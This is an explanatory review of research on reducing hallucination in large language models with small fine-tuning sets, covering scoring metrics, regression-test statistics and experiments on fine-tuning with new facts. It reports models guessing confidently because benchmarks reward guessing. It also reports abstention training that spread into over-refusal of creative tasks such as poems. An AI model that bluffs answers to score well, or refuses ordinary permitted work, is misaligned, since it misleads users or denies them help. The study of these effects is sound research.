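# Can a few thousand training examples reduce hallucination in large language models without harming their other abilities?

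## What hallucination is and what a small round of training could change

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next short piece. A hallucination is a confident false statement by such a model, or, in the words of OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a "plausible but false" one. That article summarises a research paper from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

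Researchers also use "hallucination" for claims that don't match a supplied text, such as a summary with a figure that isn't in the article. Below, it means a false claim about the world unless otherwise noted. Some researchers try to reduce these errors with a short extra round of training on a few thousand chosen examples, without redoing the large-scale training that produced the model. What this extra round could plausibly change depends on how a model comes to answer questions.

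### From predicting text to answering questions

Developers build a chat assistant in two stages. First they train a model, called a base model, only to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. Given the birthday question, a base model may well continue with another quiz question, because lists of questions are common on the web. All later training is called post-training, and it turns the base model into an assistant that replies.

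Post-training relies mainly on three methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce given answers to given prompts: the birthday question, say, paired with the reply "I don't know". Preference training uses pairs of answers with a mark on the better one, so that "I don't know" might beat "3 July". The common method is direct preference optimization (DPO). For a prompt x with a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻, DPO minimises

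−log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant that controls how close the model stays to that copy. The loss falls as the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that score higher more likely. For instance, the model might try to give the birthday ten times and get a point each time the date is right.

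A developer can apply any of these methods to all of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) takes less computation because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. These contain less than 1% as many weights as the model, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026). A team could store its birthday fix as a small separate file and leave the original model unchanged.

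Parametric knowledge is the set of facts a model can produce from its weights, without looking anything up. It includes Einstein's birthday for most large models, but it evidently did not include Kalai's for DeepSeek-V3, so that model should have abstained. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025), who surveyed the subject, define abstention as a model's refusal to provide an answer, and here the term also covers saying it is unsure. A model that abstains more will usually make fewer errors even if its parametric knowledge is unchanged, but it will usually give less correct content too. Coverage is the amount of correct content a model gives.

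### Why a trained model guesses

Kalai and colleagues make a two-part argument, with one part for each stage of training. In the first part, they show that a base model will produce errors even if its training text contains none.

Producing a valid statement is in a sense harder than recognising one. A base model assigns a probability to every plausible statement, so anyone can use it as a true-or-false classifier: count a statement as valid if its probability exceeds a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that the classifier's mistakes carry over to the model's own output:

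error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

V is the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones. For birthdays, the ratio of V to E is tiny, since each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold with how often such statements occur in real text. Training on prediction pushes δ towards zero, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would improve the predictions.

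The bound matters where true statements are hard to tell from false ones. Spelling follows patterns, so models rarely misspell words, but birthdays follow no pattern. A model can learn a date that appears in thousands of documents, but a date that appears only once, in an obituary, gives it too little information to distinguish that date from the 364 alternatives. Kalai and colleagues use an estimator from Alan Turing, which uses the share of items seen exactly once to estimate how much remains unseen. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is a rule of thumb for large collections of text. The exact theorem subtracts several corrections, one of which is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, or 12 percentage points at a million examples and half a point at a billion.

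None of this makes hallucination inevitable in a finished assistant. A program that answered a fixed list of questions and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would predict text badly. Post-training can move a model in that direction, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it has not moved further because of how models are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with probability p of being right earns p on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so guessing scores higher on average whenever p is above zero, even at 1 in 365. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives only partial credit. Developers use these scores to choose between models, so they tend to choose models that guess.

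The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but there is less evidence that such grading is why hallucination persists. Kalai and colleagues surveyed benchmarks; they did not train the same model under two grading rules and compare the results.

OpenAI illustrates the point with two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini gets slightly more right than gpt-5-thinking-mini and almost three times as many wrong. But these are different models, so the gap could reflect many things besides willingness to guess. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, more informative experiment. A similar pair of models answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, once in the ordinary way and once with a note that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess. The last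 column below is the number of right answers divided by the number attempted.

| Source and model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Precision on attempted answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 |
| OpenAI: gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 46 |
| Kalai and colleagues: o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | 21 |
| Kalai and colleagues: GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | 43 |
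| Kalai and colleagues: o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 | 20 |
| Kalai and colleagues: GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 | 22 |

With the same weights and knowledge, GPT-5-mini had an error rate of 21% in the ordinary run and 77% when an added instruction pushed it to answer. Its lower error rate in the ordinary run therefore came almost entirely from answering fewer questions. Most of its abstentions avoided errors, since only about one in eleven of the extra guesses was right. But by abstaining, the model also gave up more than a quarter of the right answers it could produce when pushed.

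### Adding knowledge, or changing when the model answers

A round of training could lower the error rate by adding knowledge, so that the model gets more questions right, or by changing when the model answers without changing what it knows. A few thousand examples are much better suited to changing when it answers.

A model has to learn arbitrary facts one at a time, because learning one person's birthday doesn't help it with the next. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes an attempt to teach an 8-billion-parameter assistant 800 pairs of medical terms and identifier codes. The researchers wrote five phrasings of each pair, which made 4,000 training examples, and trained the model on them for up to 20 passes. At five examples per fact, a few thousand examples cover only a tiny fraction of the facts a model could be asked about. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker,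 Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) calls supervised fine-tuning (SFT) "a poor vehicle for injecting new knowledge" for this sort of reason, and considers retrieval or further pretraining better suited. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can even cause hallucinations, an effect that *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) measures.

Learning when to answer is a different kind of lesson. Becker and colleagues point out that SFT strongly shapes whether a model answers, how much detail it gives and how confident it sounds. The rule "answer if you are likely to be right, otherwise say so" applies to every question, so a model might learn it from a modest number of examples.

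A small round of training can teach a model to decline questions it would get wrong only if something inside the model already separates what it knows from what it does not. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart that gives some evidence of this. It shows that on multiple-choice questions, the pretrained GPT-4's probabilities match its rate of success well, though the match is worse after reinforcement learning. The chart does not settle the matter for open questions, because choosing among four options is easier than recalling a date unprompted. Where the internal signal is weak, the model may learn a cruder rule, such as declining whenever a name sounds obscure. It would then abstain on questions it could have answered correctly, which is called over-refusal.

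In a middle case, training changes how well a model expresses what it knows. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examines 300 trivia questions that a base model had answered correctly and its fine-tuned version got wrong under exact-match grading. In 77.3% of the cases, the problem was the format or length of the answer, and a prompt with four worked examples recovered 90% of them. So a small round of training can raise or lower a model's test score without much changing what it knows.

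### The early case for small datasets, and its limits

Enthusiasm for small training sets dates from 2023. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 curated prompts and answers, with no further training. On 300 test prompts, human judges rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better 43% of the time, and tended to prefer them to those of a related model trained on 52,000 examples. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) studied models that take images as well as text. People corrected the false passages in about 1,400 responses, and the corrections were used for preference training. On a test of 146 items, the share of responses with any hallucination (here, a claim unfaithful to the image) fell from 74.7% to 55.5%. The model's score for detailed description also fell, from 79.7 to 75.3. Fine-tuning on an ordinary set of questions about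 images alone produced half of the drop in hallucination.

Zhou and colleagues generalized their results into the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and that later training only selects the style and format of its replies. Part of this has held up. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) lists several results in which small, carefully chosen sets match or beat large, weakly filtered ones. But LIMA's judges chose the answers they preferred, which is a poor test of whether the answers were true. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares a model fine-tuned on the LIMA data with one fine-tuned on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA-style model gave many wrong answers in mathematics and still won more of the preference comparisons. *Reinforcement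 Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) summarizes such findings as showing that style can stop improving after as few as 100 examples, while reasoning keeps improving with more data.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to make the hypothesis measurable. They ask how short a program can be and still reach a given score on a task, if it has access to a model's weights. Their tasks were mathematics, translation and instruction following, and for some of these a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance. Base models typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes before their scores levelled off, and post-training shortened the programs by several orders of magnitude. The study did not test abstention. If abstention behaves like these tasks, a post-trained model would learn it from a small training set more easily than a base model would.

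### Three designs that all get called small

That difference matters because experimenters call at least three different designs "small", and a capability regression (a drop in performance on tasks the training was not meant to affect) means something different in each.

One kind of small training round modifies a finished assistant. For example, *ConfQA* (2025), from Meta, asks an existing model factual questions, then trains it to repeat its answer where it was right and to say "I am unsure" where it was wrong. This training could damage the many abilities the assistant gained from large-scale post-training, so the natural comparison is the same assistant before and after.

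Becker and colleagues instead use only a small curated set for SFT. They train a 4-billion-parameter base model on 3,468 prompts with edited answers, so there is no earlier assistant to damage. Their main comparison is with the same base model trained on the unedited answers. A model can show no harm in that comparison and still be a much weaker assistant than one with full post-training.

The small set can also be mixed into a larger SFT dataset. In *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026) built a dataset of 31,487 responses to 11,151 questions about terms that do not exist, then used LoRA to train on a mixture of part of it and general instruction data. The fair comparison is with a model trained for the same total amount on the general data alone. Because the general data also give the model practice on ordinary tasks, finding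 no harm in this design is only weak evidence that the same examples would be harmless if used alone to train a finished assistant.

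## How a fall in errors and a loss of ability are measured

All of these comparisons need a score for hallucination and a way to detect any loss of other abilities. The choice of score matters because the same change in a model can look like a large improvement on one score and a slight decline on another.

### Scores for short answers

Short factual questions are the easiest to grade. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* and used a language model to grade each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The three counts are c, i and a, and their total is N.

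A hypothetical model is tested on 1,000 questions before and after a small round of training. Before, it gets 500 right and 300 wrong and abstains on 200. Afterwards, it gets 400 right and 100 wrong and abstains on 500. The table below gives the common scores for both tests, including the F-score that Wei and colleagues use and the hallucination rate that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) define in *AA-Omniscience*.

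| Score | Formula | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct share (accuracy) | c / N | 50% | 40% |
| Incorrect share | i / N | 30% | 10% |
| Abstained share | a / N | 20% | 50% |
| Correct minus incorrect | (c − i) / N | 20% | 30% |
| Precision on attempted answers | c / (c + i) | 62.5% | 80% |
| Hallucination rate | i / (i + a) | 60% | 16.7% |
| F-score | 2c / (N + c + i) | 55.6% | 53.3% |

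Accuracy fell by a fifth and the hallucination rate by almost three quarters. One number that captures the trade is the count of correct answers lost per error removed:

(500 − 400) / (300 − 100) = 0.5

Given this ratio, if a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses k points, the retrained model scores higher whenever k is above 0.5. It is therefore the better choice for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than half as much harm as a right answer does good. Wei and colleagues suggest a penalty of this kind, with k chosen to suit the use. At k = 9, a model needs to get more than 90% of its attempted answers right to score above zero. At k = 1, the score is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) call this "factuality" in *ConfRAG*, the paper that describes the ConfQA training.

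If the original model in the example had withheld 300 of its 800 answers at random, it would have lost about 1.7 correct answers for each error removed, and its precision would have stayed at 62.5%. Its hallucination rate would still have fallen from 60% to about 27%. A lower hallucination rate is therefore not evidence that a model has learned which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Higher precision is better evidence, though precision can also rise because the model's answers have improved.

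A model can make fewer errors after training because its answers are better or because it answers fewer questions. To find out which, an experimenter can tell the versions from before and after training to answer every question, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini. If accuracy is then the same, the training changed only which questions the model answers. Comparing the results for each question also helps, since a net loss of 100 correct answers might consist of 150 losses and 50 gains.

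The F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and precision. Wei and colleagues warn that it leaves an incentive to guess. Under the formula in the table, one more attempt raises the F-score whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current score. A model with an F-score of 53.3% would therefore raise it by guessing whenever the guess had more than a 27% chance of being right.

### AA-Omniscience

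The testing company Artificial Analysis built AA-Omniscience to penalise guessing. Its original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated agent writes the questions from authoritative sources and discards those that are ambiguous or too easy for current models. The model under test has no search tool, and its prompt says to answer only if confident. A second language model grades the answers, with an extra category for partially correct ones. If p is the number of those, the two main scores are

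Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The invented model above has no partially correct answers, so its index rises from 20 to 30.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because its denominator leaves out correct answers. A model with 900 correct answers, 60 wrong answers and 40 abstentions has a rate of 60%, the same as the invented model before training, though it gives a false answer to only 6% of the questions. One weakness of the index is that a model that always abstains scores 0, which, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested. Even random abstention raises the index of a model that starts below zero.

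Scores from different versions of the benchmark are not comparable. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026) renames the index "Net Score" and drops questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores even though the models had not changed. Developers can test their own models on the 600 questions that the company made public at launch (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025).

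### FActScore and the effect of refusals and length

A biography contains dozens of claims, so a single grade for the whole text says little. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split each text into short statements with one piece of information apiece and check every statement against a source such as Wikipedia. For a response y,

f(y) = supported claims in y / all claims in y

and FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts the model answers. Human annotators checked biographies of 183 people this way. ChatGPT's had about 35 claims each, and its FActScore was 58.3%. Min and colleagues also built an automatic version whose estimates came within two percentage points of the human scores.

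This definition leaves refusals out of the average, whereas Becker and colleagues count a refusal as a fully supported response. If each answer in the invented example were a text with one claim, the original FActScore would equal precision and rise from 62.5% to 80%. Becker and colleagues' version would equal (c + a) / N and rise from 70% to 90%, and a model that refused everything would score 100% on it.

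Counting refusals as fully accurate can raise a FActScore substantially. Recall Rewrite, the main method that Becker and colleagues propose, produced a model that refused to write 252 of 500 biographies and had a FActScore of 76.4%. The refusals contributed 50.4 of those points, which works out to an average of about 52% for the biographies the model did write. Becker and colleagues report the refusals separately and say that the score reflects a more conservative policy, but a reader who saw only the 76.4% would think the biographies were far more accurate than they were.

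A model can also raise its FActScore just by writing less. Min and colleagues found that claims late in a biography are less accurate than early ones, perhaps because models start with well-documented facts such as nationality and because early mistakes lead to later ones. If 16 of the first 20 claims in a biography are true but only 10 of the last 20 are, the whole text scores 65%. Stopping halfway would raise the score to 80% but leave out ten true claims.

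A gain in precision on long answers is hard to interpret without a measure of coverage. Becker and colleagues measure coverage by counting supported claims. Huang and colleagues use a related measure, VeriScore, which also includes recall. They set the number of claims needed for full marks on recall at the median number that models produce on a set of prompts.

### Errors by automatic judges

Language models do most of the grading, and they are usually accurate on short answers. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded SimpleQA answers and disagreed with the grader on two. The reference answers are a bigger source of error. After a third person answered 1,000 of the questions, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the benchmark was faulty.

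*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) argues that when a judge scores one model before and after training, the judge's biases cancel if they are the same both times, unless the judge cannot detect any of the change. But abstention training changes the kind of answer being scored, so the judge's biases may differ between the two measurements.

For *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) ran the SimpleQA grader ten times on each response and examined the cases where its grades varied most. Recurring patterns included hedges, soft refusals and claims that the information does not exist. Abstention training is likely to make such responses more common. If a judge marked 10% of the invented model's abstentions as wrong answers, it would add 20 errors before training and 50 after, and the measured gain in precision would shrink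 from 17.5 points to about 12. A judge that counted hedged false answers as abstentions would overstate the gain.

SimpleQA counts a wrong answer as incorrect even if the model says it is unsure, so a model gets no credit for learning to hedge its guesses.

Software that extracts the final answer from a longer response can cause larger scoring errors than any judge. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), changing only the extraction rule raised one model's score from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same responses to a set of mathematics problems.

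### What the usual regression tests sample

To look for regressions, experimenters rerun a few public benchmarks.

- **MMLU** has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. It mostly samples academic knowledge.
- **MMLU-Pro** has 12,032 harder questions, with ten options each and more need for reasoning.
- **GSM8K** consists of school mathematics problems, 1,319 of them in its test set. Only the final answer counts.
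- **HumanEval+** has 164 short programming tasks, and the grader runs the model's code against test cases.
- **IFEval** has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words.
- **HarmBench** contains harmful requests that a safe model should refuse.

Some of these tests can miss a decline even in the abilities they are meant to measure. Becker and colleagues use a version of HumanEval+ that counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. If a model's chance of solving a task fell from 60% to 40% per attempt, the task would still be counted as solved more than 99% of the time, although a user who asked only once would be less likely to get a correct solution.

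A model that refuses every request gets a perfect safety score on HarmBench. Training that makes a model more hesitant could therefore improve its HarmBench result while making it less useful, so the model also needs to be tested on harmless requests. Small samples also make the results less precise. Kaplan used 35 HarmBench requests, so each one accounts for almost three percentage points.

### The smallest loss a test can detect

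A benchmark score is an estimate from a sample of questions. With a true-or-false grade for each of n questions and a score s, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives its standard error as

SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

The standard error of a score is the typical distance between that score and what the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For a score of 82.7% on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, it is √(0.827 × 0.173 / 14,042), or about 0.3 points. For a score of 57.5% on IFEval, it is about 2.1 points.

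If all that is known is the total score of each version, the standard error of the difference is about √2 times as large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a loss, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the true loss must be about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. (The 2.8 is 1.96 for the false-alarm rate plus 0.84 for the chance of detection.)

A paired comparison is more precise because it uses the results for each question. Questions that both versions get right, or both get wrong, do not help show which is better. Noise comes only from the share d of questions on which they disagree, and the standard error of the measured difference is about √(d / n) for n questions when the true difference is small. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, studied models altered to run more efficiently, for which d is typically about 10%. They calculate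 that, at that rate, ignoring the pairing overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2 for a model that gets half the questions right.

The table applies these formulas to baseline scores from Huang and colleagues for the MMLU tests and from Becker and colleagues for the rest. The columns after the number of items are in percentage points, and the last column assumes 10% disagreement.

| Test | Items | Standard error of one score | Smallest detectable loss, totals only | Smallest detectable loss, paired |
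|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| IFEval | 541 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 3.8 |
| HumanEval+ | 164 | 2.9 | 11.4 | 6.9 |

So MMLU can reveal a loss of about one point, but an experimenter who compares only total scores could miss a ten-point loss on HumanEval+. Fine-tuning may change more answers than did the alterations Kübler and colleagues studied. At 20% disagreement, the figures in the last column would be 1.4 times as large.

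These calculations assume that the questions are independent, which is often false. Haas and colleagues found that SimpleQA includes 119 questions about the founding of Colombian municipalities. A model that fails one of these will probably fail others. Miller found that the standard error for a reading test with many questions per passage tripled once he allowed for the grouping.

Testing on several benchmarks creates the opposite risk, which is finding a difference where none exists. If there are no real differences, five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one significant result. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such analyses, re-examined a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

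### Repeated answers and repeated training runs

Models can give different answers to the same question on different attempts, and averaging over several attempts reduces this noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of HumanEval, which has 164 tasks. If two models score near 50% and the experimenter compares only their total scores from one attempt each, the difference has to reach 11 points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models task by task and averaging over several attempts lowers that threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

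Training twice with the same recipe produces slightly different models, because the order of the examples and other random choices vary from run to run. Testing one model repeatedly can't measure this variation. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, and each of two recipes is run once, a gap of up to 2.8 points could be due to luck in training, even on a benchmark with unlimited questions. Averaging five runs of each recipe would reduce this to about 1.2 points.

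Singh compared two methods of compressing models, which means storing their weights in fewer bits. Both methods rely on a small random sample of text, and drawing a new sample reversed which method scored higher in five of eight comparisons. Because random choices can affect results this much, a claim about a training method needs several training runs. A single run can support a claim only about the model it produced.

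### Why "no significant difference" is not "no loss"

Becker and colleagues report that Recall Rewrite scored 54.3% on IFEval, against 57.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. The 95% confidence interval for the change, calculated from those overall scores alone, runs from a loss of 9.1 percentage points to a gain of 2.7. The drop is not statistically significant, but these scores don't rule out a loss of about nine points.

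*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives a procedure for showing that a loss is negligible. The researcher declares the largest acceptable loss before the experiment, and afterwards checks whether the whole confidence interval for the change in score lies above that limit. If the largest acceptable loss is two points, the limit is −2, so an interval from −1.5 to +0.5 would pass and one from −3 to +2 would not.

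Singh calculated how many questions a test needs for an 80% chance of showing that two versions of a model score within two points of each other. Assuming no true difference between the versions and typical rates of disagreement for compressed models, MMLU needs 2,164 questions, GSM8K 1,184, MMLU-Pro 827 and IFEval 800. IFEval has only 541 prompts, so it is too small even under these favourable assumptions. Halving the margin to one point quadruples the number of questions needed, which makes GSM8K too small as well. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and found none with a margin declared in advance.

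Kaplan also checks the test itself. He compares two samples of answers from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference, and then damages models by known amounts to see what the test can detect. An experimenter could do the same here by training a model to refuse a known fraction of ordinary requests and checking whether the regression tests detect the change.

### What the tests leave out

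MMLU would probably do badly on that check. An evaluator can score a multiple-choice test by reading the probability the model gives each option, without letting it write a reply. Miller recommends this method because it reduces noise. A model scored this way cannot abstain, so it could refuse half of its users' questions and keep its MMLU score.

IFEval requires written replies, which let Becker and colleagues find the cause of the 3.2-point drop. The Recall Rewrite model refused 30 of the 541 prompts, most of them creative-writing tasks. On the rest, it scored 56.3%, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning at 56.5%. Over-refusal had spread from factual questions to tasks such as writing a poem, where there was little to get wrong. The total score alone would not have distinguished this from noise or from a general decline in following instructions.

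A direct test of abstention must include questions the model should answer as well as ones it should decline. UnknownBench, which Becker and colleagues also use, mixes ordinary questions with ones that involve invented concepts or false premises. It measures the share of unanswerable questions that the model refuses and the share of its refusals that were justified. But it consists only of questions, so it is a weak test of refusals in creative or practical work.

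The usual suites also leave out long conversations and the use of tools such as search engines, and Becker and colleagues say they tested neither. Artificial Analysis runs two suitable benchmarks. In one, a model handles bank customers' problems through a series of tool calls, and in the other, it answers questions about documents of up to 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In such tasks, a model might give up when unsure of a fact it could have looked up.

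Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, also needs its own test, because training could improve a model's decisions about when to answer without making its stated confidence more reliable. Wei and colleagues ask the model to give a percentage confidence with each answer, then check whether, for example, answers given with 75% confidence are right 75% of the time. They also ask each question 100 times and compare how often the most common answer appears with how often it is right.

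Finally, a regression test applies only to the configuration tested. Huang and colleagues obtained their lowest hallucination rates with a prompt telling the model to answer only if confident, but ran MMLU and MMLU-Pro without it. Those two scores measure the retrained model under ordinary prompting and do not show how it would perform with the cautious prompt.

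## When fine-tuning on new facts makes models hallucinate more

A small training set of true answers can make a model hallucinate more if some of those answers are new to the model. Several researchers had guessed that training on such answers teaches a model to state things it has no basis for. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*

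### Sorting facts by what the model knows

The questions came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had fixed forms such as "Where is X located?" and "Who is X married to?". To find out which answers the base model knew, Gekhman and colleagues asked it each question 170 times. They used ten prompts, each with four different worked examples, and from each prompt took the model's most likely answer and 16 more sampled with some randomness. They then sorted the facts into four groups.

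- **Highly known:** the most likely answer was right with all ten prompts.
- **Maybe known:** it was right with some of them.
- **Weakly known:** it was never right, but at least one sampled answer was.
- **Unknown:** all 170 answers were wrong.

About a third of the facts were labeled unknown. The label seems accurate, since no model got more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions right after fine-tuning.

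Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of 6,142 questions each. They varied the share of unknown facts from none to all, kept the mix of question forms the same, and trained for up to 50 passes. They tested the models on other questions. The models answered every test question, so any fall in accuracy was an equal rise in hallucination.

### Slow to learn, then harmful

The models learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy usually peaked after five to ten passes through the training data, when a model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. The unknown examples had done almost no harm by then, since leaving them out gave nearly the same accuracy. With further passes the model learned them too, and its accuracy fell. When half the training examples were unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8%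 after 50 passes.

The effect is clearer when each training set is drawn from a single group. All the sets below have 6,142 examples, and the figures are percentages of test questions answered correctly.

| Training facts | All questions, stopped early | All questions, 50 passes | Highly known questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
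| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 | 41.8 | 95.5 |

When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training early, the model trained on unknown facts still answered 95.6% of the highly known questions correctly. After 50 passes through the training data, it answered only 55.8% correctly. The maybe-known training set worked best. It raised accuracy on maybe-known test questions to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% for the highly known set, so training on facts a model only partly knows seems to help it recall similar ones.

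A simple regression fits the results from all the mixtures well (R² = 0.86):

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of the set that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned)

By this formula, learning the unknown half of a mixed set lowers accuracy by about 4.2 points, matching the drop Gekhman and colleagues observed. Accuracy also fell on seven question forms that were absent from training, though the coefficient was smaller, at −3.0. For example, learning where places are could make a model worse at naming a company's founder.

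Stopping training early avoids most of the damage, but a developer needs questions held out from training to find the stopping point. If the training set covers many tasks, the best stopping point may differ for each. The experiment also used only one model and very short answers.

### Replacing unknown answers with "I don't know"

Gekhman and colleagues also replaced each unknown answer in the half-and-half mix with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model attempted rose from 43.0% to 61.8% and was still 61.8% after 50 passes.

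Most of that gain came from answering fewer questions. Out of 100 test questions, the model trained on the original labels got 43 right and 57 wrong when training was stopped early. The model trained on the relabelled data got about 36 right and 22 wrong, and abstained on 41. It lost about 0.2 correct answers for each error it avoided, whereas withholding answers at random would have lost about 0.75. So it had learned something about which of its answers were likely to be wrong. Long training also reduced its correct answers by less, from about 36 to 34 per 100, compared with 43 to 39 for the model trained on the original labels.

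### Interference with stored facts

Gekhman and colleagues suggest that training a model to give answers it has no basis for teaches it to do the same elsewhere. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* proposes instead that new facts interfere with similar facts the model has already stored.

The researchers first reproduced the effect in Qwen 2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other highly known facts peaked at 93% within two passes through the training data, then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy ended at about 96%. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters lost 11 to 12 percentage points on highly known facts and 18 to 19 on maybe-known ones.

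To test the explanation, the researchers invented places and assigned each to a country. Some had names spliced together from real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. Training on a million places with realistic names lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on places with random identifiers never lowered it by more than about 4. The model learned all the invented facts in both cases. If the cause were a habit of answering without knowledge, or a lack of storage, the type of name should not have mattered.

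Replacing one or two pieces of each spliced name with pieces of identifiers gave results between those for spliced names and those for identifiers. The researchers also measured how closely the base model's internal representation of each name resembled those of real cities. The table shows the results for 10,000 new facts.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
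| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Spliced, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Spliced, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Spliced | 0.71 | 10.3 |

A simple model of memory explains why resemblance would matter. Suppose the network represents each place x by a vector kₓ and each country y by a vector u_y, and gives the country with the highest score. One training step on a new fact, that place j is in country a, changes the score of country y for a stored place h by

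η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

Here η is the learning rate, ū is the average country vector weighted by the model's current probabilities, and the angle brackets measure how far two vectors point the same way. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore raises the score of Greece for Milan, in proportion to the resemblance between Bergadena and Milan. The model gets Milan wrong once Greece overtakes Italy. Over many new facts, the chance of this rises with

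η √(S/d) / m

where S is the sum of the squared overlaps between the new places and Milan, d is the number of dimensions and m is Italy's original lead.

The researchers present this as a guide to which facts are damaged most, but it predicts the amount of damage poorly. If we use the similarities in the table in place of the overlaps, a million identifiers have about 40 times the accumulated overlap of 10,000 spliced names. Yet the identifiers did less than half as much damage.

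The experiments make it unlikely that models hallucinate more simply because they run out of storage. They are weaker evidence against the idea that models learn a habit of guessing, because a model might learn to guess only about things that look like place names, which would produce the same pattern. The experiments also tested only one question form, so they don't explain why Gekhman and colleagues found harm in other forms.

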